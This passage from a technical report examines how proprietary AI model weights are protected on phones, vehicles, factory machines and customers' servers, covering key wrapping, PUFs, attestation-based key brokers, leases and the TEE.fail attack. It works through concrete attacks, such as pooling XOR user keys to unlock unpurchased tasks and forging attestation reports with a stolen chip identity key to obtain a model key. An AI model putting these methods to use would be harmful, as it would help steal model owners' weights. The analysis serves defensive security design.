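However, the formula assumes that revocation protects the next release immediately. With a delay of 100 days, as in 2007, a version released at the start of the delay would lose about two-thirds of its value before the revocation took effect. Studios also release new films constantly, so a new header soon has something to protect, but an owner who releases two versions a year may wait months before revocation has a new version to protect.

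A leak of an old film does limited damage because the film's value to its studio is mostly the money it can still earn. But an AI model that can help someone write malicious software can still do so after its price has fallen. A thief can also train stolen weights further, so an old version may give a competitor a head start on a newer model.

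## Encrypted models on phones, vehicles and factory machines

A company that puts an AI model on a phone, in a car or on a factory machine cannot watch the device. Since 2019, researchers have designed several ways to give each device its own secret. In most of these designs, that secret only protects a model key that all the devices share.

### What the 2019 proposal left open

VanNostrand and colleagues suggested a different key for each pair of device and model, but only in one sentence about future work, and they did not build it. Their test board, a Raspberry Pi 3, had no hardware for storing keys securely.

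The researchers instead studied where a device can put the weights after decrypting them. Most phones have TrustZone, a trusted execution environment in Arm processors that runs a small "secure world" beside the ordinary operating system. The secure-world software they used gave each program only about 7 MB of memory, while a well-known image model designed for phones needed 630 MB. They therefore proposed decrypting a model one layer at a time and discarding each layer before loading the next.

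They estimated the cost for a small image classifier with 11 layers. Each layer requires a switch into the secure world and another back out, at 75.1 microseconds per switch. The device also has to decrypt 191,790 bytes, at a measured 163.7 nanoseconds per block:

22 × 75.1 µs + 191,790 × 163.7 ns ≈ 33 ms

Without protection the classifier took 8.23 ms, so protection added about four times that. But this calculation counts the time to decrypt a whole block for every byte. If a block is 16 bytes, as in the standard cipher AES, the extra time is only about 3.6 ms. In either case, the device has to decrypt the entire model each time the model runs, so the extra time grows with the model's size.

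### Tessera, layer by layer

*Tessera*, which Animan Naskar of the Indian Institute of Technology Ropar published in April 2026, moves the decryption into hardware. Naskar designed it for chips whose main processor and AI accelerator share one memory, as in many phones and NVIDIA's Jetson boards for robots and vehicles. Unencrypted weights in that memory are easy to steal. On a Jetson AGX Xavier, Naskar recovered every byte of three models using an ordinary administrator account, without exploiting a software flaw.

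The design has three layers of keys. The bottom layer is the chip's RSA key pair, which is 2,048 or 4,096 bits long. The private key in this pair is the identity key fused into the chip, and only the secure enclave, a small isolated processor, can use it.

The middle layer is the model key, a 256-bit AES key. To wrap it for a device, the developer joins it to an identifier for the app and encrypts both with that chip's public key:

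B = RSA(public key of the device, K_model ‖ H_app)

H_app is a hash, a short digest, of the certificate with which the developer signs the app. When the app loads the model, the operating system passes B to the enclave. The enclave decrypts B and checks that the app requesting the model carries the right signature. Apps from other developers and tampered versions of the app get no key. Copying B to another phone doesn't help a thief, because that phone has a different private key. But an old version of the app with a known flaw would pass the check if the developer had signed it with the same certificate.

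In the top layer, the enclave writes the model key into a decryption engine that sits between the shared memory and the accelerator. The weights stay encrypted in shared memory, and the engine decrypts them 64 bytes at a time as they move into the accelerator's own memory, which the main processor cannot read.

The engine saves time by starting before the weights arrive. It encrypts a number computed from the memory address to produce random-looking bits, then combines those bits with the encrypted weights to recover the original ones. It receives the address as soon as the accelerator requests data, so it can prepare the bits while the memory is still fetching the weights. Because the bits depend on the address, a device can decrypt the file only if it loads the weights at the addresses for which the developer encrypted them. The developer can therefore send one file to many devices only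 if they all use the same addresses.

Naskar measured the two delays on three existing processors. Preparing the bits in software took 4.2 to 16.8 nanoseconds, and fetching data from memory took 38.7 to 71.6, so the bits should be ready before the data arrives. The other performance figures are modelled estimates, because nobody has made a Tessera chip. They include a throughput of 98.4% of the memory's maximum, which Naskar describes as an idealised upper bound, and a power draw of about 90 milliwatts.

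The model key inside B is still the same on every device. A thief who extracts that key from one chip can decrypt any copy of the file on an ordinary computer without the enclave, so the link to one app doesn't stop them.

As a future improvement, Naskar suggests a separate key for each layer of the neural network, so that one stolen key would decrypt only one layer. But a chip that runs the whole model has to use all of those keys, and they too would be the same on every device.

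To get the model key, a thief would have to get past the chip's protections. Naskar assumes that nobody opens the chip, disturbs it to cause errors, measures its power use or tampers with it during manufacture. These assumptions are reasonable for a first design, but a thief who buys a device can try all of these attacks except the last. The design also doesn't detect changes to the encrypted weights, so someone with physical access to the memory could flip bits and make the model misclassify things. Naskar considers this the most urgent gap to close before production.

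### A key-derivation key in the fuses

In *Protecting CPU AI On Edge TEEs*, Vandenberghe and colleagues instead have the distributor burn a key-derivation key into the device's fuses. A program in the secure world computes the model key from that key, using the counter-based function that Chen describes.

That function can take a device's serial number as an input, but this design always uses the same two words, "ekb" as the label and "encryption" as the context. Two devices therefore have the same model key only if the distributor burns the same key into their fuses, and Vandenberghe and colleagues do not specify whether it should. If every device has the same fused key, one encrypted file works on all of them. Otherwise the distributor has to encrypt the model separately for each fused key, because the design has no wrapping step.

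Version 2 of the model will have the same key as version 1 unless the distributor changes one of the fixed words. Changing "encryption" to "encryption-2" shuts out a thief who has only the model key, but no change of words shuts out a thief who has the key-derivation key. The distributor cannot replace a key in fuses.

The design has the advantage of working entirely offline. The distributor can deliver the encrypted model on a storage card, and the device can start it without a connection. An earlier system, WaTZ, needed a network because it released secrets only after remote attestation. But without a network, no key broker can check the device before it uses the key, and the owner can't revoke anything.

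The encryption also includes a check for tampering, which *Tessera* lacks, and the performance figures are measured. On a Jetson AGX Orin, an image model took 408 microseconds in the secure world and 387 outside it, a difference of 5.6%. Both runs used WebAssembly, a portable program format that spares developers from rewriting their software for the secure world. Without WebAssembly, the same model took 201 microseconds outside the secure world, so the format adds far more time than the protection does. The design doesn't use the graphics processor, and the programs in the startup tests were only 1 to 10 MiB, so it suits small image models but not a language model of several gigabytes.

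### Keys from physical variation

A manufacturer can also avoid storing a key by having each device generate one from the tiny manufacturing differences that make its chip unique. For example, differences between memory cells decide which start as 1 and which as 0 when the device switches on. A circuit that turns such differences into a key is called a physical unclonable function, or PUF. Low-end devices without secure storage can use a PUF too, because ordinary memory is enough to make one.

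*RBNN* (Qiu, Ma and colleagues, 2021) uses a PUF so that a model's abilities can be sold one at a time. It trains a single set of weights to perform up to seven tasks, such as recognising digits or classifying sounds. Each task uses the weights in a different order, set by a task key. This locks the model without encrypting the weights, because the wrong key puts them in the wrong places and the model fails.

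All devices use the same task key, because otherwise the owner would have to retrain the model for each one. To tie the task key to a device, the owner combines it with the device's PUF key using XOR, which gives 1 where two bits differ and 0 where they match. The result is a user key, which the customer receives after paying. The device recovers the task key by combining the user key with its PUF key.

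With keys of only four bits, suppose the task key for face recognition is 1011. Device A has the PUF key 0110 and device B has 0011:

User key for A: 1011 XOR 0110 = 1101

User key for B: 1011 XOR 0011 = 1000

B's user key is useless on device A, as intended. But a thief who reads the PUF key out of device A can combine it with A's user key to get 1011, which unlocks face recognition in every copy of the model.

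The XOR has a further weakness that requires no break-in at all. Suppose B's owner has also bought speech recognition, whose task key is 1100, and so has a second user key, 1100 XOR 0011 = 1111. A's owner hasn't paid for speech. If B's owner shares both user keys, A's owner can compute

1101 XOR 1000 XOR 1111 = 1010

Device A combines this with its PUF key and gets 1010 XOR 0110 = 1100, the task key for speech. The trick works because B's PUF key is in both of B's user keys, so it cancels out. As with HDCP, customers who pool their keys can compute one that the owner never issued to them. Qiu and colleagues note that an owner could combine the keys differently. Encrypting the task key with a proper cipher under the PUF key would stop this, but would not protect against a thief who reads a PUF key. Qiu and colleagues tested accuracy on the tasks, but not the complete system on a device.

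SCCH, an Austrian research centre, applied a PUF to production machines. Its paper *Hardware-Dependent Encryption for AI Models* (2024) describes encrypting only the weights that most affect a model's decisions, with a key from the machine's own hardware. This saves time and works with models that are already trained. In a prototype built with industrial partners, the model gave the expected results on the right machine and lost much of its accuracy on a cloned one.

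In this design each machine has its own model key, so a key from one machine doesn't decrypt the copy on another. The design's weakness is that it leaves some of the weights unencrypted. SCCH names fine-tuning as a major threat, in which a thief without a key copies the readable weights and trains the model a little further to make up for the missing ones.

### 100,000 encrypted files or 100,000 wrapped keys

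Suppose an owner wants to put a 4 GB model on 100,000 devices. If the owner encrypts the weights separately for each device, the distinct files add up to

100,000 × 4 GB = 400 TB

If the owner encrypts the weights once and wraps the model key for each device with 2,048-bit RSA, each wrapped key takes up 256 bytes, and together they take up

100,000 × 256 bytes = 25.6 MB

| | One model key, wrapped for each device | Weights encrypted separately for each device |
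|---|---|---|
| Distinct encrypted files | 4 GB | 400 TB |
| Wrapped keys | 25.6 MB | 25.6 MB, or none if devices derive their keys |
| Copies that one stolen model key opens | 100,000 | 1 |
| Thefts needed to get the weights | 1 | 1 |

Encrypting the copies takes little computing time. At the 4.2 nanoseconds per 64 bytes that Naskar measured on an Intel processor, one copy takes about a quarter of a second and all 100,000 take a little over seven hours. A server can encrypt each copy as a device downloads it, so the owner doesn't have to store 400 TB of encrypted copies. Each device downloads 4 GB whether the devices share a key or have separate ones.

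The main drawback of separate keys is that every copy's encrypted file is different. An app store can't send the same package to everyone, download services can't serve many users from one nearby copy, and a factory can't write the same image to every storage card. The owner also has to make a new set of files for each version.

For that price, the owner gets no protection against the first leak, since every file still contains the same weights.

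Separate encryption matters more if the thief publishes the key. A shared 256-bit key is only 64 characters of text, and anyone who has the app can use it to decrypt their own copy, much as the AACS key from 2007 opened discs that people already owned. If each copy has its own key, the thief has to pass on the 4 GB of weights instead. This won't stop a competitor from getting them, but a large file is harder to spread than a line of text. The owner can also trace a published key to a single device and revoke that device, whereas a shared key could have come from any of the 100,000.

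Separate encryption adds little overhead when the model files already differ, as when each hospital gets a version trained further on its own records. Owners who send the same model to every device can compromise by dividing the devices into groups and giving each group its own model key. With 100 groups of 1,000 devices and a 4 GB model, the encrypted files total 400 GB, and a stolen model key opens 1,000 copies.

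An owner could also encrypt 99% of the weights once and the most important 1% separately for each device, as SCCH's method suggests. That would require 40 MB per device, or 4 TB in total. But it helps only if the 99% is of little use alone, which is doubtful because a thief might make it usable by fine-tuning.

### How phone apps store their keys

All these designs assume that the device keeps its secret in protected hardware. Most Android phones have such hardware, but many apps don't use it. *KeyDroid* (Blessing, Anderson and Beresford, 2025) searched the code of 490,119 free Android apps, each with at least 10,000 downloads, for calls to the phone's protected key storage. Of the apps whose developers said they handled sensitive user data, 56.3% did not use it. Only 5.03% used the strongest kind, a secure element, which is a separate chip with its own processor and memory.

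These figures cover all kinds of keys, and few of those keys are likely to be model keys. They also make apps look safer than they are, because an app counts as using the hardware if it keeps even one key there. About 95% of the calls that set up a key came from third-party code, so many developers may not have known about these calls. An app that doesn't ask for protected storage gets a software key store, and an attacker who controls the operating system can read its keys from memory.

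One reason to avoid the secure element is that it is slow. On Google's 2023 Pixel 8, it took about three seconds to encrypt 1 MiB. At that rate, a 4 GB model would take more than three hours. Blessing and colleagues found it practical for small amounts of data, such as another key. A phone could therefore keep a wrapping key in the secure element, use it to decrypt the model key, and then decrypt the weights on its main processor, but the model key would have to leave the secure element.

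Blessing and colleagues also point out that, with all such hardware, an attacker who controls the operating system can't copy the key but can still use it through the hardware. The attacker can decrypt only what is on that phone, which may be enough to limit the damage when the key protects personal data. This protects a model owner much less, since the phone contains the whole model.

### How Apple issues model keys

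*Use model deployment and security with Core ML* (2020) describes how Apple manages model keys for developers who use Core ML, Apple's software for running models inside apps. A developer asks for a key, and Apple's servers generate it, link it to the developer's team, store it and send back a copy. The developer encrypts the model with that copy before releasing the app. When a user's phone first loads the model, the phone fetches the key from Apple and stores it securely, so it can load the model again without a network connection.

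Apple's *Encrypting a Model in Your App* still tells developers to encrypt the model when they build the app. They don't yet know which phones will install it, so every phone with that build needs the same model key. Apple protects the key on each phone, but a key extracted from one phone would decrypt every copy from that build.

Extracting the key appears to be hard. *From .mlmodel to encrypted .mlmodelc* (Pastuszak, 2026) describes a security consultant's attempt to recover a key from an iPhone app. Pastuszak found that the phone's request to Apple contains the key's identifier, the model's name and the team's identifier, but Apple had disguised the rest of the process so heavily that he could not get the key. He could still control the running app and feed the model his own inputs, which let him use someone else's model on his own device but didn't give him the weights.

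Apple's servers are also a point of failure. In July 2025, developers reported in *ML models failed to decrypt and load*, a thread on Apple's forum, that their apps could no longer get keys. One team said the fault affected all its users and was gone the next day. These accounts are hard to reconcile with Apple's statement that a phone fetches the key only once. If phones do fetch it again, Apple could withdraw a stolen key from honest users' phones within a day, but an outage can also disable the model for those users.

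One developer in the thread considered replacing the key but saw that existing users would keep the old one until they updated the app. A developer can shorten the wait by delivering the model through Apple's cloud, which can send a new model without a new app version. Even then, each phone downloads it on its own schedule.

In June 2026 Apple announced Core AI, a successor to Core ML that can run large language models on the device, as InfoQ's *Apple Launches Core AI for Apple-Silicon Optimized On-Device Generative AI* (2026) reports. The list of topics in Apple's *Core AI* documentation covers compiling and caching models but has no entry on encrypting them. Core AI may still support encryption, but a developer with an encrypted model should check before moving it.

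### Withdrawing a stolen key

The table shows what an owner could do after a theft from one device. The entries are based on how each system works, not on actual thefts.

| | What the thief takes | What it opens | How to withdraw it | How long that takes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Tessera* | The model key | Every copy of that model | A new model key for the next version, wrapped for every chip except the thief's | Until each device installs the new version |
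| *Protecting CPU AI On Edge TEEs* | The key-derivation key | Every model sent to that device, or to all devices if they share the key | Stop sending models to the affected devices, or replace them | Possibly years |
| *RBNN* | A task key | That task in every copy | Train the model again with a new task key | A training run, then an update |
| Core ML | The model key | Every copy encrypted with it | A new key and a newly encrypted model | Until each phone installs the new model |

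With *Tessera*, the owner can easily exclude the thief's chip by leaving its wrapped key out of the next release. But the owner has to know which chip to exclude, and can't tell that from a leaked model key.

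## Gemini on customers' own servers: keys released after a hardware check

A phone keeps its model key for months because it may be offline when the user opens the app. A server in a company's data centre is usually online, so a model owner can check its condition before releasing a key and keep checking while the model runs. Google leases Gemini, its family of AI models, to companies whose servers must pass such a check continuously. Google has published little about the keys, but NVIDIA and the security company OPAQUE have each described how a key broker can release a model key to a customer's server.

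### A Gemini server in the customer's building

The product is called Gemini on GDC connected API, where GDC stands for Google Distributed Cloud, a version of Google's cloud that runs on customers' premises. According to Google's documentation, the customer first buys a Dell XE9680 server with two Intel processors, 2 TB of memory and eight NVIDIA H200 graphics chips. The software runs only on this exact configuration, and each server is one deployment. The customer sends Google the server's service tags when ordering, and a Google technician visits to install the software. The customer owns the server, but Google describes it as "Google-managed hardware" on the product's front page.

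Gemini runs inside confidential virtual machines. A virtual machine is a software computer that shares a physical computer with others, and a confidential one runs in a trusted execution environment with encrypted memory. The server proves the state of these machines to Google through an Intel attestation service. This requires the customer to subscribe to the Intel service that supplies certificates for Intel's processors and to give Google the access keys.

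The server sends Google a regular signal, called a heartbeat, which depends on attestation and an uninterrupted internet connection. If the heartbeat fails for more than 30 minutes in a row, the virtual machines shut down and stay down until it resumes. Google's documents describe this as a consequence of a lost connection or a failed attestation, but Google could presumably also cut off a customer by refusing the heartbeat.

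The offer is still limited. Google (2025) released it as a public preview on 3 September 2025. In the summer of 2026, Google's *Support for Gemini on GDC connected API on Distributed Cloud connected* still described it as a preview, with Google setting up each deployment. The documentation listed only one model, a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash.

Other companies are putting proprietary models on customers' premises in a similar way. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* names Dell and SpaceXAI, which protect model weights on Dell's servers, and Deepgram, which does the same for its voice models.

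### What Google's documents leave out

Google does not say whether each deployment has its own model key, where the key is kept while the server is off, or whether the server has to fetch it again after a shutdown.

The last point matters most if somebody steals the whole server. If Google sends the key each time the server starts, the thief can't decrypt the weights once the server loses power, because its memory empties and Google can refuse to send the key again. If the server keeps a wrapped copy on its own drives, the thief has everything needed to decrypt the weights, and only the processor's protections prevent the thief from doing so.

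The documents describe using Intel's method to attest the virtual machines but don't mention the graphics chips. Those chips have to hold the decrypted weights while the model runs, and the H200 can attest to its own state. Google may well check the graphics chips too.

The server has six 15.36 TB drives for the virtual machines' data, presumably including the encrypted weights. A customer who attacks their own server would therefore already have an encrypted copy of Gemini and need only the key. As on phones, separate model keys would protect only other customers' copies of the model.

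Google can tell its customers apart because it knows every server's service tag. It could therefore cut off one deployment without affecting the others, however it manages keys.

### How a broker releases a key to one launch

OPAQUE published its design, the Weight Custody Manifest (WCM), in September 2026 as an open standard that any model owner can use. It is still a developer preview. Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* quotes Imran Siddique, OPAQUE's chief platform officer, on its purpose: "WCM protects the model from the customer."

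The manifest is a signed file that travels with the encrypted weights. It identifies the weights and lists the measurements of approved software, where a measurement is a hash of the software the server has loaded. Both the model's builder and the custodian, who runs the key broker, sign it. Siddique explains the rest of the process in the Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*. In simplified form, it runs as follows:

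1. The server starts the approved software in a protected environment. The software creates a new key pair for this launch, with a public half P and a private half that stays in protected memory.
2. The broker sends a challenge, n, which is a random number that it will accept only once.
3. The processor signs a report with its identity key. The report contains the software's measurement, m, and a hash of the challenge and the new public key:

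   R = Sign(identity key, m ‖ H(n ‖ P))

4. If the manifest requires it, the graphics chip supplies signed evidence as well.
5. The broker checks that the signatures lead back through a chain of certificates to a chip maker it trusts, that nobody has revoked those certificates, that n is the number it just sent, and that m is on the manifest's list.
6. If everything passes, the broker encrypts the model key with P and sends the result, C = Encrypt(P, K_model). The server decrypts it with the private half and can then decrypt the weights.

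The challenge stops an attacker from replaying an old report, as in the NVIDIA design. The public key P protects against an attacker whose machine sits between the broker and a genuine server. Such an attacker could pass the broker's challenge to the genuine server and send the valid report back to the broker. Without P in the report, the broker might then send the model key to the attacker. The broker instead uses P to encrypt the model key so that only the genuine server can read it. If the attacker substitutes their own public key, it won't match the hash in the report.

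The server makes a new key pair at each launch, so a recorded copy of C is useless after a restart. The model key inside C may still be the same for every customer, as in *Tessera*, unless the owner encrypts the weights separately for each deployment.

NVIDIA's verifier applies similar tests. NVIDIA's reasons to refuse a key include unexpected firmware, disabled security features and a graphics chip in an unapproved state. The tests for new installations in NVIDIA's *Appendix E. Failure Modes and Acceptance Tests* also require a refusal if the disk image or even the number of virtual processors differs from the approved build.

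None of these checks stops a thief who has the chip's identity key, as the TEE.fail attack showed. Help Net Security points out that a valid signature can't show whether it came from the chip or from the thief.

### Who is trusted with what

A proprietary model on a customer's server involves parties who don't trust one another. NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* describes the problem from three sides. The model owner fears that whoever runs the server will copy the weights. Whoever runs the server fears that the model owner's software contains something malicious, and the owner of the data fears that either of them will read it. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* divides up the responsibilities. The main ones are:

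| Party | Trusted to | Not trusted with |
|---|---|---|
| Model owner | Define the approved software and protect the model | The customer's infrastructure, stored data or logs |
| Customer | Decide what data goes in and what the system may log | Unencrypted weights or model keys |
| Operator of the server | Keep it running and start it correctly | Unencrypted weights, model keys or decrypted memory |
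| Supplier of the security software | Make attestation work correctly and fix flaws | Model keys, unless it also runs the release service |
| Key-release authority | Apply the release policy and keep an audit record | Administering the server, by default |

Keeping the last row separate from the operator's row protects the model, because someone who both administers the server and decides which measurements count as approved could approve a version of the software that copies the weights out.

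That separation is harder to maintain on a customer's premises. In NVIDIA's workflow, the model provider loads its keys into a key manager there. NVIDIA's *Reference Implementations* describes a version, using software from the security company Fortanix, in which the model provider controls the model-key policy and the customer controls the infrastructure. The customer can't change the policy through the normal controls, but has physical access to the machine that enforces it.

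NVIDIA says the design doesn't stop physical attacks or side channels, which are leaks through things like timing or power use. This gap is moderate for a server in a rented cloud, where the customer has no access to the building, but large on the customer's own premises. The design guards against theft by the customer's administrators through software, but not if they open the case. Microsoft recommends physical controls for what measurement cannot detect, but here the customer would supply them.

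The design also doesn't protect against flaws in the model-serving software. The broker confirms that a server runs the approved program, but an approved program with a bug that leaks memory still passes because its measurement is the same every time. Siddique similarly points out that an approved program with an export function will still export the weights after passing every check. The model owner therefore has to review the software before approving it, and withdraw the approval if someone later finds a flaw.

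NVIDIA also excludes a compromised administrator of the attestation or key-release service, and denial of service. The operator can always switch the server off, which harms the customer more than the model owner.

### What the manifest's public tests cover

OPAQUE published 91 tests along with WCM, and its reference software passes all of them. The tests cover the signatures on the manifest, the decision to release a key, the handling of the key afterwards, and the records that link a modified model to the original. Help Net Security reports 32 tests at the first level, 37 at the second, 12 at the third and 10 at the fourth.

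All 91 use synthetic evidence. The suite uses made-up certificates in place of the chip makers' and skips the cryptographic checks on graphics chips. Siddique calls it a self-test of the reference software, not independent certification.

The public demonstration is even simpler. It runs the broker and the server's software as a single Python program on an ordinary computer, with a placeholder for the model key. When Siddique ran it with an approved measurement, the broker released the placeholder. When he changed the measurement, the broker refused because the new value was not on the manifest's list. This confirms that the new standard's decision rule works as written, but the demonstration did not test whether it protects a real key.

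OPAQUE says it has also run the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 graphics chip and on AMD and Intel servers in Microsoft's and Google's clouds. That is better evidence that real chips produce reports the broker can read, but it doesn't test what happens when a hostile customer owns the server. Help Net Security advises model builders to test the hardware they plan to use.

### A lease in place of rotation

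A lease expires by itself, so it protects the owner even if nobody rotates the keys. WCM requires the server to renew its authorisation at set intervals. If the server misses a renewal, it must stop answering requests and wipe the model key from memory. Google's heartbeat has a similar effect, with a limit of 30 minutes.

The difference is large when nobody notices a theft. Suppose that at a random moment, a thief steals a credential that lets them run the model. If the owner replaces credentials once a year, the thief can use it for six months on average. If the permission lapses every 24 hours and the thief can't renew it, the average is 12 hours, and access ends without the owner having to discover the theft or contact the other customers.

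The lease stops a thief automatically only if the thief can't renew it. A physically stolen server can't renew if the broker accepts requests only from the customer's network. A server whose software has changed can't renew either, because its measurement no longer matches. But an intruder who uses an approved server through its normal interface leaves the evidence unchanged, so the server keeps renewing. A thief with a stolen identity key can sign a new report for every renewal. In those two cases, the lease does nothing until somebody notices the theft, but then lets the owner end it quickly.

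NVIDIA's reference design is weaker on this point than WCM. NVIDIA describes attestation as typically "a one-time startup event". If the model provider disables a key, the server can't decrypt the model the next time it starts, but a copy that is already running doesn't need the key again, so a customer can keep using it by not restarting. The Fortanix version sends attestation heartbeats, but NVIDIA lists them among the signals operators should monitor, not as a reason to stop the model.

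Checking only at startup means attestation doesn't delay individual requests. The encryption does slow the system slightly. NVIDIA tested an open model with 397 billion parameters on an HGX B300 server and found that throughput fell by 1.0% to 7.5%, depending on the length of the requests and how many arrived at once. Repeating attestation in the background would probably add little to that slowdown, so speed is a poor reason to check only at startup.

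No lease binds a thief who has already copied the model key or the weights to another computer, and copying them can be quick. A model key is only 32 bytes long. The decrypted weights are larger, but not large enough to make 30 minutes a short time. Google's certified server has network ports that carry 100 gigabits, or 12.5 gigabytes, per second. At full speed, a model of 1 TB would leave through one port in

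1,000 GB ÷ 12.5 GB per second = 80 seconds

A lease would have to expire within about a minute to interrupt such a transfer, and every brief network fault would then stop the model.

Wiping may also fail. Siddique warns that a Python program can record a key as erased while the key is still in memory. The decrypted weights must be erased too, and they are spread across the memory of several graphics chips. Switching the server off would be more reliable, but the operator who would have to do it may be the suspect.

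### Servers that never connect

Google sells an air-gapped version of its platform, one with no link to outside networks, to customers that can't accept a constant connection. Google states in its datasheet that the product needs no connection to Google's cloud or the internet and is "built to remain disconnected in perpetuity". SC Media's *Google brings Gemini AI to on-premises data centers* lists three Singaporean government agencies and the Japanese telecoms company KDDI among the first users of Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud.

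Google can't remotely switch off a model on disconnected servers, yet the Gemini model it offers there is newer than the one its documentation lists for connected servers. Lagonsin (2026) reported on 30 October, in *Google adds AI & partner tools to air-gapped cloud*, that Gemini 3.5 Flash is now generally available on air-gapped systems, along with NVIDIA's HGX B300 servers to run it. In July, Google announced that Indian companies could also run Gemini entirely within their own infrastructure, without a public internet connection (The New Indian Express, *Google localises Gemini AI for regulated sectors, expands enterprise push in India*, 2026). The main customers for the air-gapped platform are in defence, intelligence and critical infrastructure, and Google may be relying on these customers' guards, contracts and reputations more than on cryptography.

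A planned third version falls in between. According to a Taiwanese news report, *Google 將 Gemini 引進主權雲 斷網仍可獨立運作一年* (葉, 2026), Google plans to bring Gemini to Google Cloud Dedicated, a cloud that local partners operate for European customers. The partner can run the system for up to 12 months without contact with Google and can block Google's updates. Google has not announced a launch date. Google also offers these customers a way to keep the root keys for their own data outside its infrastructure. This protects the customer from Google, but it does not protect the weights from the customer or the partner.

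The table compares how an owner could end a customer's permission under each arrangement, assuming that the server still follows the rules and nobody has copied the key or the weights.

| | Contact the server needs | How the owner withdraws permission | How long a running copy can continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini, connected | Constant | Refuse the heartbeat | 30 minutes |
| NVIDIA's reference design | At each start | Disable the model key | Until the next restart |
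| WCM | At intervals the parties choose | Refuse the next renewal | Until the current lease ends |
| Google Cloud Dedicated (Gemini planned) | At least once in 12 months | Refuse contact | Up to 12 months |
| Gemini, air-gapped | None | Visit the site, or stop delivering new versions | No stated limit |

Google's description of the air-gapped platform doesn't mention an expiring lease like the ones Microsoft recommended in September 2026. Microsoft asks disconnected sites to verify and enforce the rules locally. Where the hardware can't protect the model or supply acceptable evidence, Microsoft advises delaying the risky operation or repeating the check first. This is sensible for a factory that can wait a day for a connection, but not for a military site that has chosen permanent isolation, because it will never have a connection to wait for.

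Most of the hardware check still works offline. A broker inside the site can send a fresh challenge, compare measurements and follow the chain of certificates, but it can't receive updates from outside. NVIDIA tells air-gapped customers to store the reference data for graphics chips in advance. A list stored in January won't show that a chip's key leaked in March, so the local broker would go on accepting that chip.

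Expiry dates can partly make up for this. NVIDIA's verifier rejects evidence if its reference or revocation data has expired, so an owner could set that data to expire after, say, 90 days. Somebody would then have to bring in new data on a storage device, which could be the same portable drive used for software updates. Google already instructs customers at air-gapped sites to download software elsewhere, carry it in on such a drive and verify a checksum.

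Such a lease needs a clock that the customer can't change. If permission ends on 31 December and the operator sets the server's clock back to 1 December, the software treats the lease as valid for another month. Siddique notes that anyone who deploys WCM has to connect it to a suitable time source. An online server can get the time from the broker, but an isolated one needs a protected clock in its own hardware.

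Short leases also cause more downtime for customers. Suppose a site's connection fails three times in a year, for 20 minutes, 2 hours and 10 hours, and the lease runs from the last contact. With a 30-minute lease, the model is down for 1.5 hours in the second failure and 9.5 in the third, or 11 hours in all. A 4-hour lease cuts this to 6 hours, and a 24-hour lease cuts it to none. But a customer whose permission the owner wants to end can then keep using the model for 4 or 24 hours. A bank that uses the model to draft letters may accept 11 hours of downtime, while a hospital that relies on it in an emergency department would want a longer lease.

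### The broker as a single point of failure

A key broker stores the keys in one place instead of on the customers' servers. An attacker who takes over the broker can add their own software to the approved list, or skip the check and read out the keys. If the broker serves every customer, this is as bad as stealing a master key, even when each deployment has its own model key, because the broker has them all. WCM's two signatures on each manifest make it harder for a dishonest custodian to change the rules openly, but they don't help if the broker stops verifying them.

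Outages spread the same way. In NVIDIA's design, a server that can't reach the broker or key manager won't start the model, which protects the weights. If Google's attestation service failed for more than 30 minutes, every connected Gemini deployment would presumably shut down, even if the customers' own servers and networks were working. Apple's developers had a small outage of this kind in July 2025, when their apps could no longer get model keys.

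NVIDIA's *Appendix D. Lifecycle and Change Control* recommends that staff test the broker after each update to check that it still refuses bad evidence as well as accepting good evidence. Unitree's cloud service, which gave robot keys to people who didn't own the robots, would have failed such a test with a non-owner's account. The appendix also recommends that an emergency stop on key release have a named authority, an audit record and a restart procedure.

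An owner can avoid a central broker by putting one on each customer's premises, as NVIDIA's workflow does with its key manager. An outage then affects one customer. The risk to the weights goes up, though, because a thief needs only one of the brokers. Suppose each broker has a 0.5% chance a year of falling to an attacker, and there are 30 customers. The chance that at least one falls is

1 − 0.995^30 ≈ 14%

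compared with 0.5% for a single central broker. Local brokers may also be easier targets, since the customer has physical access to them.

Another option is to split each model key between two brokers run by different companies, so that a server needs both parts. If break-ins are independent, the chance that both brokers are broken into in the same year drops to 0.5% × 0.5%, or one in 40,000. But an outage at either broker prevents a server from starting. If each is unavailable for nine hours a year at different times, customers can't restart the model for 18 hours a year.

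## TEE.fail: what one server's stolen identity key can do

A key broker checks a report's signature to confirm that the report comes from a real, protected chip. On 28 October 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the firm Synkhronix published TEE.fail, an attack in which they extracted the identity key from an Intel server and signed false reports with it. Each Intel server has its own identity key, so the researchers had only that machine's key, but it was enough to fool any service that trusted every genuine Intel server.

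### What the researchers obtained

Two similar attacks had come out about a month earlier. WireTap, also from Georgia Tech and Purdue, and Battering RAM, from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, worked on an older generation of Intel servers. TEE.fail affects newer processors, which Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) lists as the fourth and fifth generations of Xeon, and Xeon 6. All three attacks require physical access to the server.

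In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues spent less than $1,000 on equipment that hobbyists can buy second-hand. Earlier work had put the cost of such a setup at around $170,000. Their server was fully updated, and Intel's check gave it the highest trust status. With the server's identity key, they could sign a report about any software, whether or not it was running in a protected environment. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a survey by an engineer at the blockchain company Ritual, the attack takes about 15 minutes, and one forged report passed Intel's verification even though its software measurements were nonsense.

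The forged processor reports also got the researchers past NVIDIA's check on graphics chips. They presented a genuine report from a graphics chip in a different computer as their own, and the check passed while their programs ran with no protection. They didn't have to steal a key from a graphics chip, because the chip's report was genuine. They only had to forge the processor's report, which was supposed to show that a protected machine was using that chip.

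TEE.fail demonstrated this on a tool for hosting programming notebooks and on a front end for a language model, and did not report stealing any weights. The Hacker News (2025) found no evidence that anyone had used the technique in a real attack.

On AMD's newest servers, the researchers extracted a signing key that a program was using inside a protected virtual machine. A model key used the same way would presumably be at risk too, so an attacker with access to a server using that key may be able to steal it without forging anything.

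### Any genuine chip, or this particular chip

Suppose a chip maker has sold a million processors, and a model owner has 1,000 customers with one server each. Each customer's copy has its own model key. A thief who isn't a customer buys a second-hand server, extracts its identity key and asks the broker for a model key.

The thief uses an ordinary computer to sign a report containing the broker's random challenge, an approved software measurement copied from the model's manifest, and a new public key. Every check passes, so a broker that accepts any genuine chip encrypts the model key with that public key, and the thief decrypts it.

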